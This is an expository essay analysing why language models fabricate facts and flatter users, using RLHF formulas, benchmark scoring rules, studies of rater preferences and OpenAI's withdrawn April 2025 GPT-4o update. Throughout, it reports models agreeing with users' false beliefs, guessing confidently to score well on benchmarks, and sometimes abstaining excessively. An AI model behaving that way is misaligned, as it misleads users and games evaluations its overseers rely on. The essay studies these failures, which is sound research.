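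Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in simulations with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the fabrication rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the fabrication rate to stay below the share of facts seen once. When they gave extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training text, fabrication fell by half in some cases, but calibration got much worse. N-gram models are far simpler than modern assistants, but larger models show a similar pattern. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* reports that six language models fabricated two to three times as often about the rarest quarter of subjects as about the most popular. For one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the rates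 were 89% and 32%.

### Which unseen statements are true

The birthday result applies to arbitrary facts, where every possible answer is equally likely until the model has seen the right one. *Innovation* (2026) keeps a similar assumption but drops the assumption about calibration. Its bound depends on how often a model states something that was not in its training data. If a million statements are unseen and at most a thousand of them are true, then with probability at least 95%, at least 98% of the model's new statements are false.

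In science, some unseen statements are much more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that a theory that treats all unseen statements as equally plausible leaves almost no room for discovery. They trained models from two families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, and varied the share of training facts that appeared only once. Models trained with a larger share of these facts found more of the correct answers in tests drawn from after their knowledge cutoffs.

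If a share γ of a model's plausible new conjectures is true, the model makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every fabrication. That is one discovery per fabrication at γ = 0.5, and one per nine fabrications at γ = 0.1. Discoveries, like fabrications, begin as unsupported statements, so people supervising a model that does original research can't simply train it to avoid such statements. They need some way to tell which are true.

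### What this means for the inheritance reading

The inheritance reading is right that pretraining involves imitation, but the theorem doesn't depend on who wrote the text. The same bound would hold if the training text had no errors and plenty of honest admissions of ignorance, whether careful people or a machine wrote it. Removing human influence from the training data would stop models from copying human myths, but they would still invent birthdays.

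Human writing may add to the problem even when no one is bluffing. People who don't know someone's birthday usually don't mention it, so most sentences that begin "She was born on" end with a date, usually the correct one. A model trained on such sentences learns to supply a date by imitating people who had good reason to be confident.

The inheritance reading still has some support, because the bound covers only models trained to match the probabilities of text. Kalai and colleagues argue in their 2025 preprint that fabrication is inevitable only for base models. A system that answered from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else, would never fabricate. The bound therefore stops applying when a developer stops training a model to match text. The model still has no record of the missing birthdays, though, and whether it admits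 this depends on what the new training rewards.

### Teaching answers the model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning can make fabrication worse, as John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk. Suppose the person writing an example answer knows a fact that the model doesn't. Training the model to reproduce the answer will teach it little about that fact, but will teach it to give specific, confident answers to questions of that kind. If instead the model knows something the writer doesn't, and the writer puts "I don't know", the model learns to withhold what it knows. Even careful writers can make either mistake, because the right example depends on what the particular model knows, which they can't see directly. Examples written by a stronger model have the same problem, since they are likely to contain facts the weaker model doesn't know.

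Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested part of this in 2024 with a version of Google's PaLM 2. They sorted factual questions by whether the model could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown ones. The model learned the unfamiliar answers slowly, and as it did, it made more errors about facts it had known before, roughly in proportion to the number of new answers. Fabrication first fell and then rose during training, so stopping early avoided much of the increase. The experiment covered only short factual answers and one model, so it doesn't show how much of the fabrication in commercial assistants comes from the example answers used to fine-tune them.

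If mismatched examples cause fabrication, matching them to the model's knowledge should reduce it. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) tested this by training each model to keep its own answer when its confidence was high and to abstain when it was low. Fabrication fell far below its level before this training, and there was no detectable difference between this method and one that used correct answers as labels.

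However, the remedy missed wrong answers on 36% of all questions because the models gave them too confidently. The training examples for those questions were the models' own mistakes.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of fabrication on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so it beats "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. A random guess at a birthday, for example, scores 1/365 of a point on average.

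Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely loses 0.2. With t at 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and with t at 0.9 it is 9. Giving t points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, and so does any automatic check that applies either rule during outcome training.

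Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score it below a fair answer that contains fabrications. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56.

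The same thing can happen when a developer tries to reduce fabrication. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple fix on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. The table shows average scores per question on SimpleQA.

| Model | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: with fix | With 1-point penalty: original | With 1-point penalty: with fix |
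|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The fix lowers accuracy in every model and raises the penalised score in every model. A team that reports accuracy would probably drop it.

Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations do not directly cause fabrication. They argue that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and models, and so end up favouring models that guess. They do not measure how strong this effect is.

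Some evidence shows that models become more confident after pretraining. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Moon (2026), *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studied four openly documented model families and found that the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by about 9 percentage points between supervised fine-tuning and the end of preference training. These models moved towards overconfidence, although a model that stops matching the probabilities of text could instead become more willing to say "I don't know".

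The guessing account also weakens the view that this kind of fabrication persists because attempts to correct it failed. Every question in SimpleQA has a known answer, so a grader can easily recognise a wrong one. If Kalai and colleagues are right, guessing survives because the scoring gives a wrong answer and an honest refusal the same credit. People could change that rule without being able to supervise superhuman models.

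### Whether changing the score would help

Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how many points a wrong answer loses or an abstention earns. They argue that this lets one model guess in an exam and hold back when errors are heavily penalized. All four models in their test abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. When the scoring rule was stated, the two-answer fix also improved the score at every penalty, including zero, where the model used its two attempts to choose the better answer instead of abstaining. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four unmodified models scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question.

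Moon tested 12 checkpoints of smaller models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at different values of the threshold t and found little sign that they followed the rule. Adding a line that told the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line, though, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. A rise in abstention can therefore come from the wording of the prompt, so it isn't enough to show that a model is weighing the penalty for an error.

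One possible explanation is that small models cannot tell how likely they are to be right. Moon tested this by giving them the probability. The prompt showed a model its own answer, a stated chance that the answer was correct (70%, for example) and the scoring rule, then asked whether to submit the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04, so they nearly ignored the threshold even when given the probability.

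Larger models respond more but don't follow the rule closely either. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, until their average scores became negative, especially on the hardest benchmarks. Telling them to decide based on their own stated confidence did not fix this. Models can also be too cautious. Moon describes a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%.

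These results are evidence against the idea that stating the penalty is enough, but weaker evidence against the incentive account itself. If years of development have favoured guessing, a sentence in the prompt may not undo it. A better test is to train models under the new rule. Moon tried this by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on decisions that depended on the threshold, but the model did not consistently apply thresholds it had not seen. A later version trained at four thresholds did answer less often as the threshold rose, but it failed a test that Moon had specified in advance. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning with penalties could, within ten training steps, make a model stop answering questions it could still solve.

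Developers can also apply the threshold outside the model, by estimating how likely each answer is to be correct and withholding those below it. In Moon's experiments this clearly beat the prompt with the abstention line at t = 0.5. But the method depends on good estimates. When Moon calibrated them on one set of questions and used them on another, it did worse than the prompt at t = 0.75.

No scoring rule will make a model withhold a wrong answer when its confidence in that answer is near certainty. The 36% of answers in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* that were both wrong and confident are errors of this kind, and the mistakes about the car wash may be too. Someone has to know that these answers are wrong to correct them.

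## How feedback can leave an inherited flaw in place

If an assistant still flatters users after preference training, testing the finished model can't show whether its raters liked the flattery or disliked it and could not train it out, though people tend to conclude one or the other. The test result depends on how the model behaved before preference training as well as on what the training rewarded.

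### The starting model and the reward

RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π₀. If training reached the exact maximum, the final probability of each answer y to a prompt x would be

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimisation.

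At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total, so r − β · log(π/π₀) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the formula above. *EXACT* (2026) gives the full derivation and credits it to the 2023 paper by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues that introduced DPO.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from raters or from an automatic check. Practical training methods only approximate the formula, so its predictions are more reliable about the direction of change than about exact percentages.

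Now suppose a user states a false belief and the model can either agree with him (S, for sycophantic) or correct him (T, for truthful). The reward gap is r(T) − r(S), how much more the truthful answer earns. Z(x) cancels, leaving

log [π(S)/π(T)] = log [π₀(S)/π₀(T)] − gap/β

Training shifts the log-odds of the sycophantic answer by the gap divided by β, wherever they started.

### One failure rate, opposite forecasts

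Before preference training, Model A agrees with the user 90% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 9 to 1 and the log-odds are 2.20. Its reward gap is +1, in favour of the truth. With β = 1, training lowers the log-odds to 1.20, and the model agrees 77% of the time. Model B starts at 50% agreement, or log-odds of 0, but its reward gap is −1.2, in favour of agreement. Training raises its log-odds to 1.20, so it also agrees 77% of the time.

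Tests of the finished models alone will find the same failure in both, but stronger optimisation on the same rewards makes them diverge. Model C, which starts at 77% with a gap of zero, does not change.

| Model | Agrees before training | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | +1 | 77% | 55% | 14% |
| B | 50% | −1.2 | 77% | 92% | 99% |
| C | 77% | 0 | 77% | 77% | 77% |

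In Model C, the reward does not depend on whether an answer has the flaw. Both answers therefore get the same multiplier, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model at every β.

Training in several rounds has a similar effect to lowering β if each round measures drift from the model that the previous round produced. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds have the same ideal result as one round with β/k, so two rounds at β = 1 would take A to 55% and B to 92%. In the paper's experiments, the two procedures matched on the reward model's scores, but repeated rounds did significantly better on the true reward.

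Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which relates the gap to the chance that a rater picks the truthful answer, 1/(1 + exp(−gap)). A gap of +1 means raters pick it 73% of the time, and a gap of −1.2 means they pick it 23% of the time. Model A's raters are therefore right almost three times in four, yet the model still agrees with a mistaken user 77% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at β = 1 would require a gap of about 4.4, which means raters would have to choose the truthful answer about 99% of the time.

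### Four ways a flaw can survive

Raters may reward the flaw, which makes the gap negative, as with Model B. Training then increases the flaw beyond its inherited level, and more training increases it further.

Raters may oppose the flaw too weakly, as they do for Model A. The gap is positive but small compared with β times the model's starting log-odds. The flaw shrinks during training and would shrink further with a smaller β, a larger gap or a better starting model.

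The preference data may also contain little direct information about a flaw, because a comparison provides it only if one answer has the flaw and the other doesn't. With few such pairs, the gap may be close to zero, and the starting model then determines the outcome, as for Model C. But a reward model scores every answer, including kinds it has no data on, so it may still develop a gap by accident from some other quality that tends to accompany the flaw. That happened with OLMo 3, where most of the rise in capitulation came from the choice of models that wrote the preference data.

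Feedback can also leave some fabrication in place. When a test gives no credit for "I don't know" and no penalty for errors, a blind guess at someone's birthday scores almost the same on average as admitting ignorance, so whether the model guesses depends largely on habits from earlier training.

Finally, the model may almost never produce the better answer. The formula assumes that training weighs every possible answer, however rare, but real training samples some answers and rewards those. If a model gives the truthful answer once in 10,000 attempts and training draws eight answers to the prompt, the chance that the truthful one is among them is below 0.1%. Training can't reinforce an answer it doesn't sample, however large the gap. When the answer does turn up, the drift penalty discourages making it more likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty applies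 to raising the probability of answers that were unlikely under the starting model.

An auditor can tell these cases apart with three measurements on questions with known answers. She can sample the starting model many times and count the truthful answers. She can give the reward model matched pairs of truthful and flawed answers and compute the difference in scores. She can also ask raters which answer in each pair is better. She can then strengthen the optimisation and check whether the flaw changes as predicted.

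| Case | Truthful answers from the starting model | Reward model's gap | Raters shown both answers | Flaw under stronger optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters reward the flaw | Present | Negative | Prefer the flawed one | Grows |
| Raters oppose it too weakly | Present | Positive but small | Prefer the truthful one, not reliably | Shrinks |
| Nobody asked the raters | Present | Near zero, or accidental | May clearly prefer the truthful one | Stays put, or drifts with the accident |
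| Better answer almost never sampled | Nearly absent | Positive, often large | Clearly prefer the truthful one | Stays put until someone supplies the answer |

The remedies differ, as the tests do. Collecting more comparisons helps if raters were never asked to compare the two answers, but it entrenches a flaw that raters reward. If the model never produces the right answer, example answers help. In a troubling variant of the third case, raters do compare the two answers but split evenly because they can't tell which is true. The gap is again zero, but more comparisons will not change it.

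### From raters' choices to the model's behaviour

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out what the formula implies for real models, which choose among a vast number of answers. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the prompt conveys.

Their first theorem shows that training increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when the starting model's agreeing answers get a larger multiplier, exp(r/β), on average than its correcting ones. The change also scales with p(1 − p), where p is the starting rate of agreement. That factor is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and about 0.01 for one that agrees 99% of the time, so training hardly changes a model that almost always agrees or almost always corrects.

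The second theorem covers weak optimisation, where only average rewards matter. If agreeing with the user gets a higher average reward than correcting them, a little training makes the model more sycophantic.

Under strong optimisation, the few highest-scoring answers can outweigh the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while a correcting answer scores 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Corrections average only 0.5, so under weak optimisation (β = 5) a model that starts at 50% agreement rises slightly, to 51%. Under strong optimisation (β = 1), the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh the rest, and agreement falls to about 15%. The reverse can happen if a few agreeing answers are extremely persuasive. The test of strengthening the optimisation therefore needs several settings of β, because a small rise from one setting to the next doesn't guarantee that the flaw will keep growing.

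The third theorem extends the argument to best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Sycophancy rises if answers that agree with the user are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. An auditor can therefore use best-of-N sampling to probe a reward model without training anything.

The fourth and fifth theorems show how the gap arises from raters' preferences. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one matter. If the reward model's assumptions fit the raters' choices, the gap favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in these pairs is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the average must exceed a margin that depends on the error.

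Average log-odds can favour a different answer from a majority vote. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat the correction 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth, which are outrageous, beat it 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, which slightly favours correction. Counting votes for and against flattery can therefore mislead, especially when most preferences are mild.

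The sixth theorem shows that the smallest change to the reward that stops training from making a model more sycophantic is a fixed deduction for agreeing with a false belief. For Model B the deduction is 1.2, and its sycophancy then stays at 50%. For Model A the deduction is zero, because training was already reducing its sycophancy, and A still ends at 77%. The change therefore prevents training from amplifying sycophancy but does not remove what a model inherited from pretraining. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested whether it preserves the other benefits of preference training.

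### What raters have rewarded

The best-known evidence on raters' choices is a few years old and concerns models that developers have since replaced. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's published helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the raters' choices in 71.3% of comparisons it had not seen, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

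Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that an answer would win, though not always the best. The effects were small, with no feature changing an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, other things being equal. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of only 0.24, which would take an evenly split model to 56% agreement at β = 1 but to 92% at β = 0.1. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning. When the user is wrong, agreement and truthfulness favor different answers, so the gap is the difference between their effects.

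The analysis didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong, so some of the reward for agreement may have been deserved. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made that separation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to score each answer from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched human experts' on about 92% of test items. They applied the model to three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's data (HH-RLHF), votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, and Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

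| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin, all claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Preferred answers were a little more agreeable overall, often because the user was right. On invalid claims, Arena voters strongly favoured validation when the claim was moral or interpersonal, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the broad claim that annotators teach models to flatter. Their results suggest that who does the rating matters a good deal, but they did not train a model on any of the datasets.

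Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards will favor sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief the answer should correct. This may explain part of the difference, because Arena voters rate answers to their own questions. The three projects also differ in their instructions, their models and the topics people raised, so the comparison is suggestive but doesn't test the conjecture.

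Training uses the gap between the reward model's scores for agreeing and correcting answers, which Shapira and colleagues also measured. They took questions from Sharma's benchmark in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct them, then scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

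They then used best-of-N sampling from a different model to test whether the sign of the gap predicted the effect of optimisation. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This makes the result the clearest evidence that raters' preferences can amplify the flaw.

The size of the gap is less certain. The two sets of instructions may have produced different tones as well as different verdicts, and reward models can score an encouraging tone higher whatever the verdict. One of the sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour, where there is no mistake to correct. The reward models also have at most about 7 billion parameters, while companies often use much larger private ones. Even at face value, the result means the reward scored correction higher on most prompts. If a model remained sycophantic on those prompts,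 the reward would have opposed sycophancy too weakly or the corrective answers would have been missing from training.

### Weak opposition and missing answers

Sharma and colleagues found signs that Claude 2's training opposed sycophancy only weakly. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, which they took as a sign that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had contributed to it. They reasoned that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have trained it out, but it persisted, and two forms increased: praising a text more because the user likes it, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

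Yet using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model reduced repetition of users' mistakes. The two procedures started from different models and used different prompts, and the gap is an average over the answers a particular model writes. The same reward model can therefore reduce a flaw in one setting and increase it in another.

In "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models," the most useful experiment for separating a rater's errors from a lack of truthful answers covers 266 common misconceptions. The researchers prompted a model to agree persuasively with each one, drew 4,096 answers, and had a reward model pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer picked by Claude 2's reward model was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. With an imaginary perfect rater, which always prefers a truthful answer if there is one, the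 figure was still about 25%.

The perfect rater fails only when none of the 4,096 answers is truthful. So no method of selecting among that model's answers could have prevented about a third of the failures on the hardest questions. The reward model's choices caused the other two thirds. Because the researchers had instructed the model to be sycophantic, the 25% is not an estimate for ordinary assistants. But training that draws far fewer answers per question would more often draw no truthful answer.

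In the same experiment, five crowd-workers without internet access compared each persuasive sycophantic answer with a truthful one that explained the user's error. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the truthful answer corrected the user without explaining why, the reward model preferred the sycophantic answer 95% of the time across all misconceptions. Some of that preference may be for explanation over bluntness, and a developer can change it by supplying better-written corrections.

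### Questions nobody asked the raters

In the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, between 40% and 70% of comparisons were ties on agreeableness. The raters' choices in those pairs give no direct feedback on sycophancy. Most people collecting preference data wanted to know which answer was more helpful, so even a large dataset can contain little feedback on a particular flaw.

Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees, then had Claude 2's reward model score the answers as before. The answers it picked were consistently less sycophantic. The reward model had evidently learned something about which answers were truthful that the usual scoring did not fully use. Even with the added exchange, it fell well short of the perfect rater.

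When the rater is a language model, it grades answers using a written guide, or rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy, but some of the rubrics still rewarded it. The social harmony rubric favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small, 3-billion-parameter Llama model against each rubric and against a matching one that rewarded the opposite of the value.

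After 1,000 training steps, the models trained for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained for the opposites. The difference had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end. A flaw grows like this when the reward favours it, although here the reward did so because of the rubric's wording, not because anyone liked flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had chosen these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

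The changes were small compared with the flaw's overall rate. A model trained with a neutral grader agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so nearly all of the behaviour was present under every rubric. This evidence suggests that the rubrics had only a weak effect on a habit the Llama model mostly had already, much as a gap near zero would. A longer or stronger run might have changed it more.

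### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawal of its April 2025 ChatGPT update is the best-documented case from a commercial product. OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a fuller account on 2 May, it said the update had combined a new signal from users' clicks with fresher data and better use of the assistant's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seemed to have weakened the main reward signal's restraint on sycophancy.

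Under the formula, this can happen without any rater changing his mind. When a developer combines several signals, the overall gap is the weighted sum of their gaps. Suppose the main signal has a gap of +1 and users' clicks have a gap of −2. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a total of +0.4, so training reduces sycophancy, while weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give −0.2, so training increases it. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI published none of its own, but its account fits a gap that went from positive to negative. The users who clicked were also rating answers to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues suspect produces the most sycophantic rewards.

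Memory may have contributed in a different way. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested this on 14 models by placing a short profile of the user directly before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by as much as 21 points in GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. The experiment involved no training, so what a developer puts in the prompt can make a model more sycophantic even if the rewards stay the same. An auditor comparing a model before and after training therefore has to hold the prompt fixed.

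OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and had not made it an explicit item in hands-on testing, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers were more concerned about the model's changed tone and style. The problem became clear within two days of the model entering general use. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

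OpenAI has since said it will treat problems of personality, deception and hallucination as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good. Its account cannot show how much of the flattery came from the clicks, because the other changes shipped at the same time. OpenAI also does not report how sycophantic the model was before reinforcement learning, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery the update added and how much the earlier signals had failed to remove.

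## The argument that outcome-trained systems will lose these flaws, and the tests of it so far

The usual response to a flaw that survives feedback is to collect better feedback. The inheritance reading suggests a different one, which is to train the next system less on what people write and prefer and more on whether its work succeeds. That would remove sycophancy and fabrication only if four claims hold:

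1. Both flaws come mainly from imitating humans.
2. Automatic checks of results penalise both flaws.
3. Stronger systems will owe more of their behaviour to outcome training than today's do.
4. Outcome training does not replace these flaws with others that are equally bad.

The conclusion depends on all four claims. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%.

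### Who holds these claims

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the fullest case for training on outcomes. Silver and Sutton expect AI systems to learn less from human data and much more from the results of their own actions. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

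Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained on human ratings cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They call these ratings human prejudgement because an expert rates a health assistant's advice or a proposed experiment before anyone has tried it. A grounded reward measures what happened, such as a student's exam results, the strength of a new material or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by reporting that a cake tasted good instead of predicting from the recipe that it will.

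Silver and Sutton also expect imitation to pass on errors. An agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People replaced each way of thinking by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton conclude that an agent needs the same contact with the world to overturn the assumptions it inherits. They extend the warning to agents trained "to match human expert answers". This is a problem for the inheritance reading, because many automatic checks compare a result with an answer that a person wrote, and so reward a common human mistake when that answer contains one.

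Silver and Sutton's argument is about ability, since they worry about assumptions that limit what an agent can discover. Applying it to flattery and invented dates takes a further step.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" predicts that experience will eventually "dwarf" the human data that AI systems learn to imitate. Its example is AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, or about a thousand for each human one.

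Other researchers accept parts of the argument. Kalai and colleagues think fabrication persists because of how developers score answers, which implies that better scoring would penalise it. Marks and colleagues expect much heavier post-training to make models less like their base models, though they had not yet seen this happen. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, replied to Silver and Sutton in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future systems will be reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows how to make such agents follow human wishes or care about human welfare.

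None of these writers defends all four claims specifically for flattery and fabrication. The inheritance reading combines a forecast about training with separate findings about where the flaws begin.

### What survives of the claim about imitation

The argument can still rest on the claim that learning to continue or copy text produces a good part of both sycophancy and fabrication, whoever wrote the text. The stronger claim, that both flaws come mainly from imitating humans, goes too far. Recent models learned much of their tendency to give in to users from demonstrations that AI assistants had helped to write, and a model trained on accurate text would still make up birthdays it didn't know. Outcome training does not score a model on how well it matches anyone's text, so it could in principle remove habits copied from either people or other assistants.

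### Outcome training and agreement with users

Yang and colleagues also ran their three benchmarks on OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after outcome training, which follows preference training in both models. Higher scores again mean more sycophancy.

| Benchmark | Model | After preference training | After outcome training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (facts) | OLMo 3 | 63.8 | 67.9 | +4.1 |
| | Tülu 3 | 45.1 | 45.7 | +0.6 |
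| 2022 opinion questions | OLMo 3 | 81.8 | 93.5 | +11.7 |
| | Tülu 3 | 92.0 | 93.5 | +1.5 |
| ELEPHANT (advice) | OLMo 3 | 87.9 | 86.8 | −1.1 |
| | Tülu 3 | 73.7 | 74.0 | +0.3 |

Sycophancy rose in five of the six comparisons. OLMo 3's agreement with users on opinions rose 11.7 points, more than it did during either SFT or preference training. After this rise, the model sided with the user on more than 90% of the questions.

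The formula that relates rewards to behaviour helps to explain the Tülu 3 results. A mathematics problem with a stored answer usually includes no user opinion, so checking the answer does not directly reward agreement or disagreement. The reward gap is then close to zero and the starting habit should survive, which is roughly what happened. OLMo 3's rise looks more like the result of an accidental gap, in which something that helped the model pass its checks also made it more agreeable. Yang and colleagues could not trace the cause in the data because the developers release only prompts and rewards for reinforcement learning, without the kind of answers that could be scored for earlier stages.

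Both models are small and had one training run each, so the rise in OLMo 3 may not recur elsewhere. Still, the results count against the expectation that outcome training removes sycophancy as a side effect, because none of the scores fell by more than about a point.

A cleaner test would use models trained without raters or copied demonstrations. The developers of OLMo 3 trained five such models, called RL-Zero, by reinforcement learning straight from the 7-billion-parameter base model. Huang and Cai tested them in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* in two formats, one with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels and one with the markers that the developers use in chats. The scores below are again the share of the remaining prediction error that the base model's pattern of yielding removes, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

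| RL-Zero model | Plain labels | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Code | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| General | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Mix | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| IF (instruction following) | 0.33 | 0.05 |

In the ordinary lineages that Huang and Cai studied, the median score was 0.03. Much more of the base model's pattern survives when developers skip SFT and preference training, and the models trained on mathematics and code keep nearly all of it in the plain format. A reward gap near zero would produce this result, since training a model to solve equations does not reward it for changing how it responds to a user who disagrees about a moral question.

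The inherited habit was strong. The OLMo 3 base model was 54 percentage points more likely to abandon a verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. When the user switched from calling an act acceptable to calling it wrong, the model's probability of answering "wrong" rose by 84 points on average.

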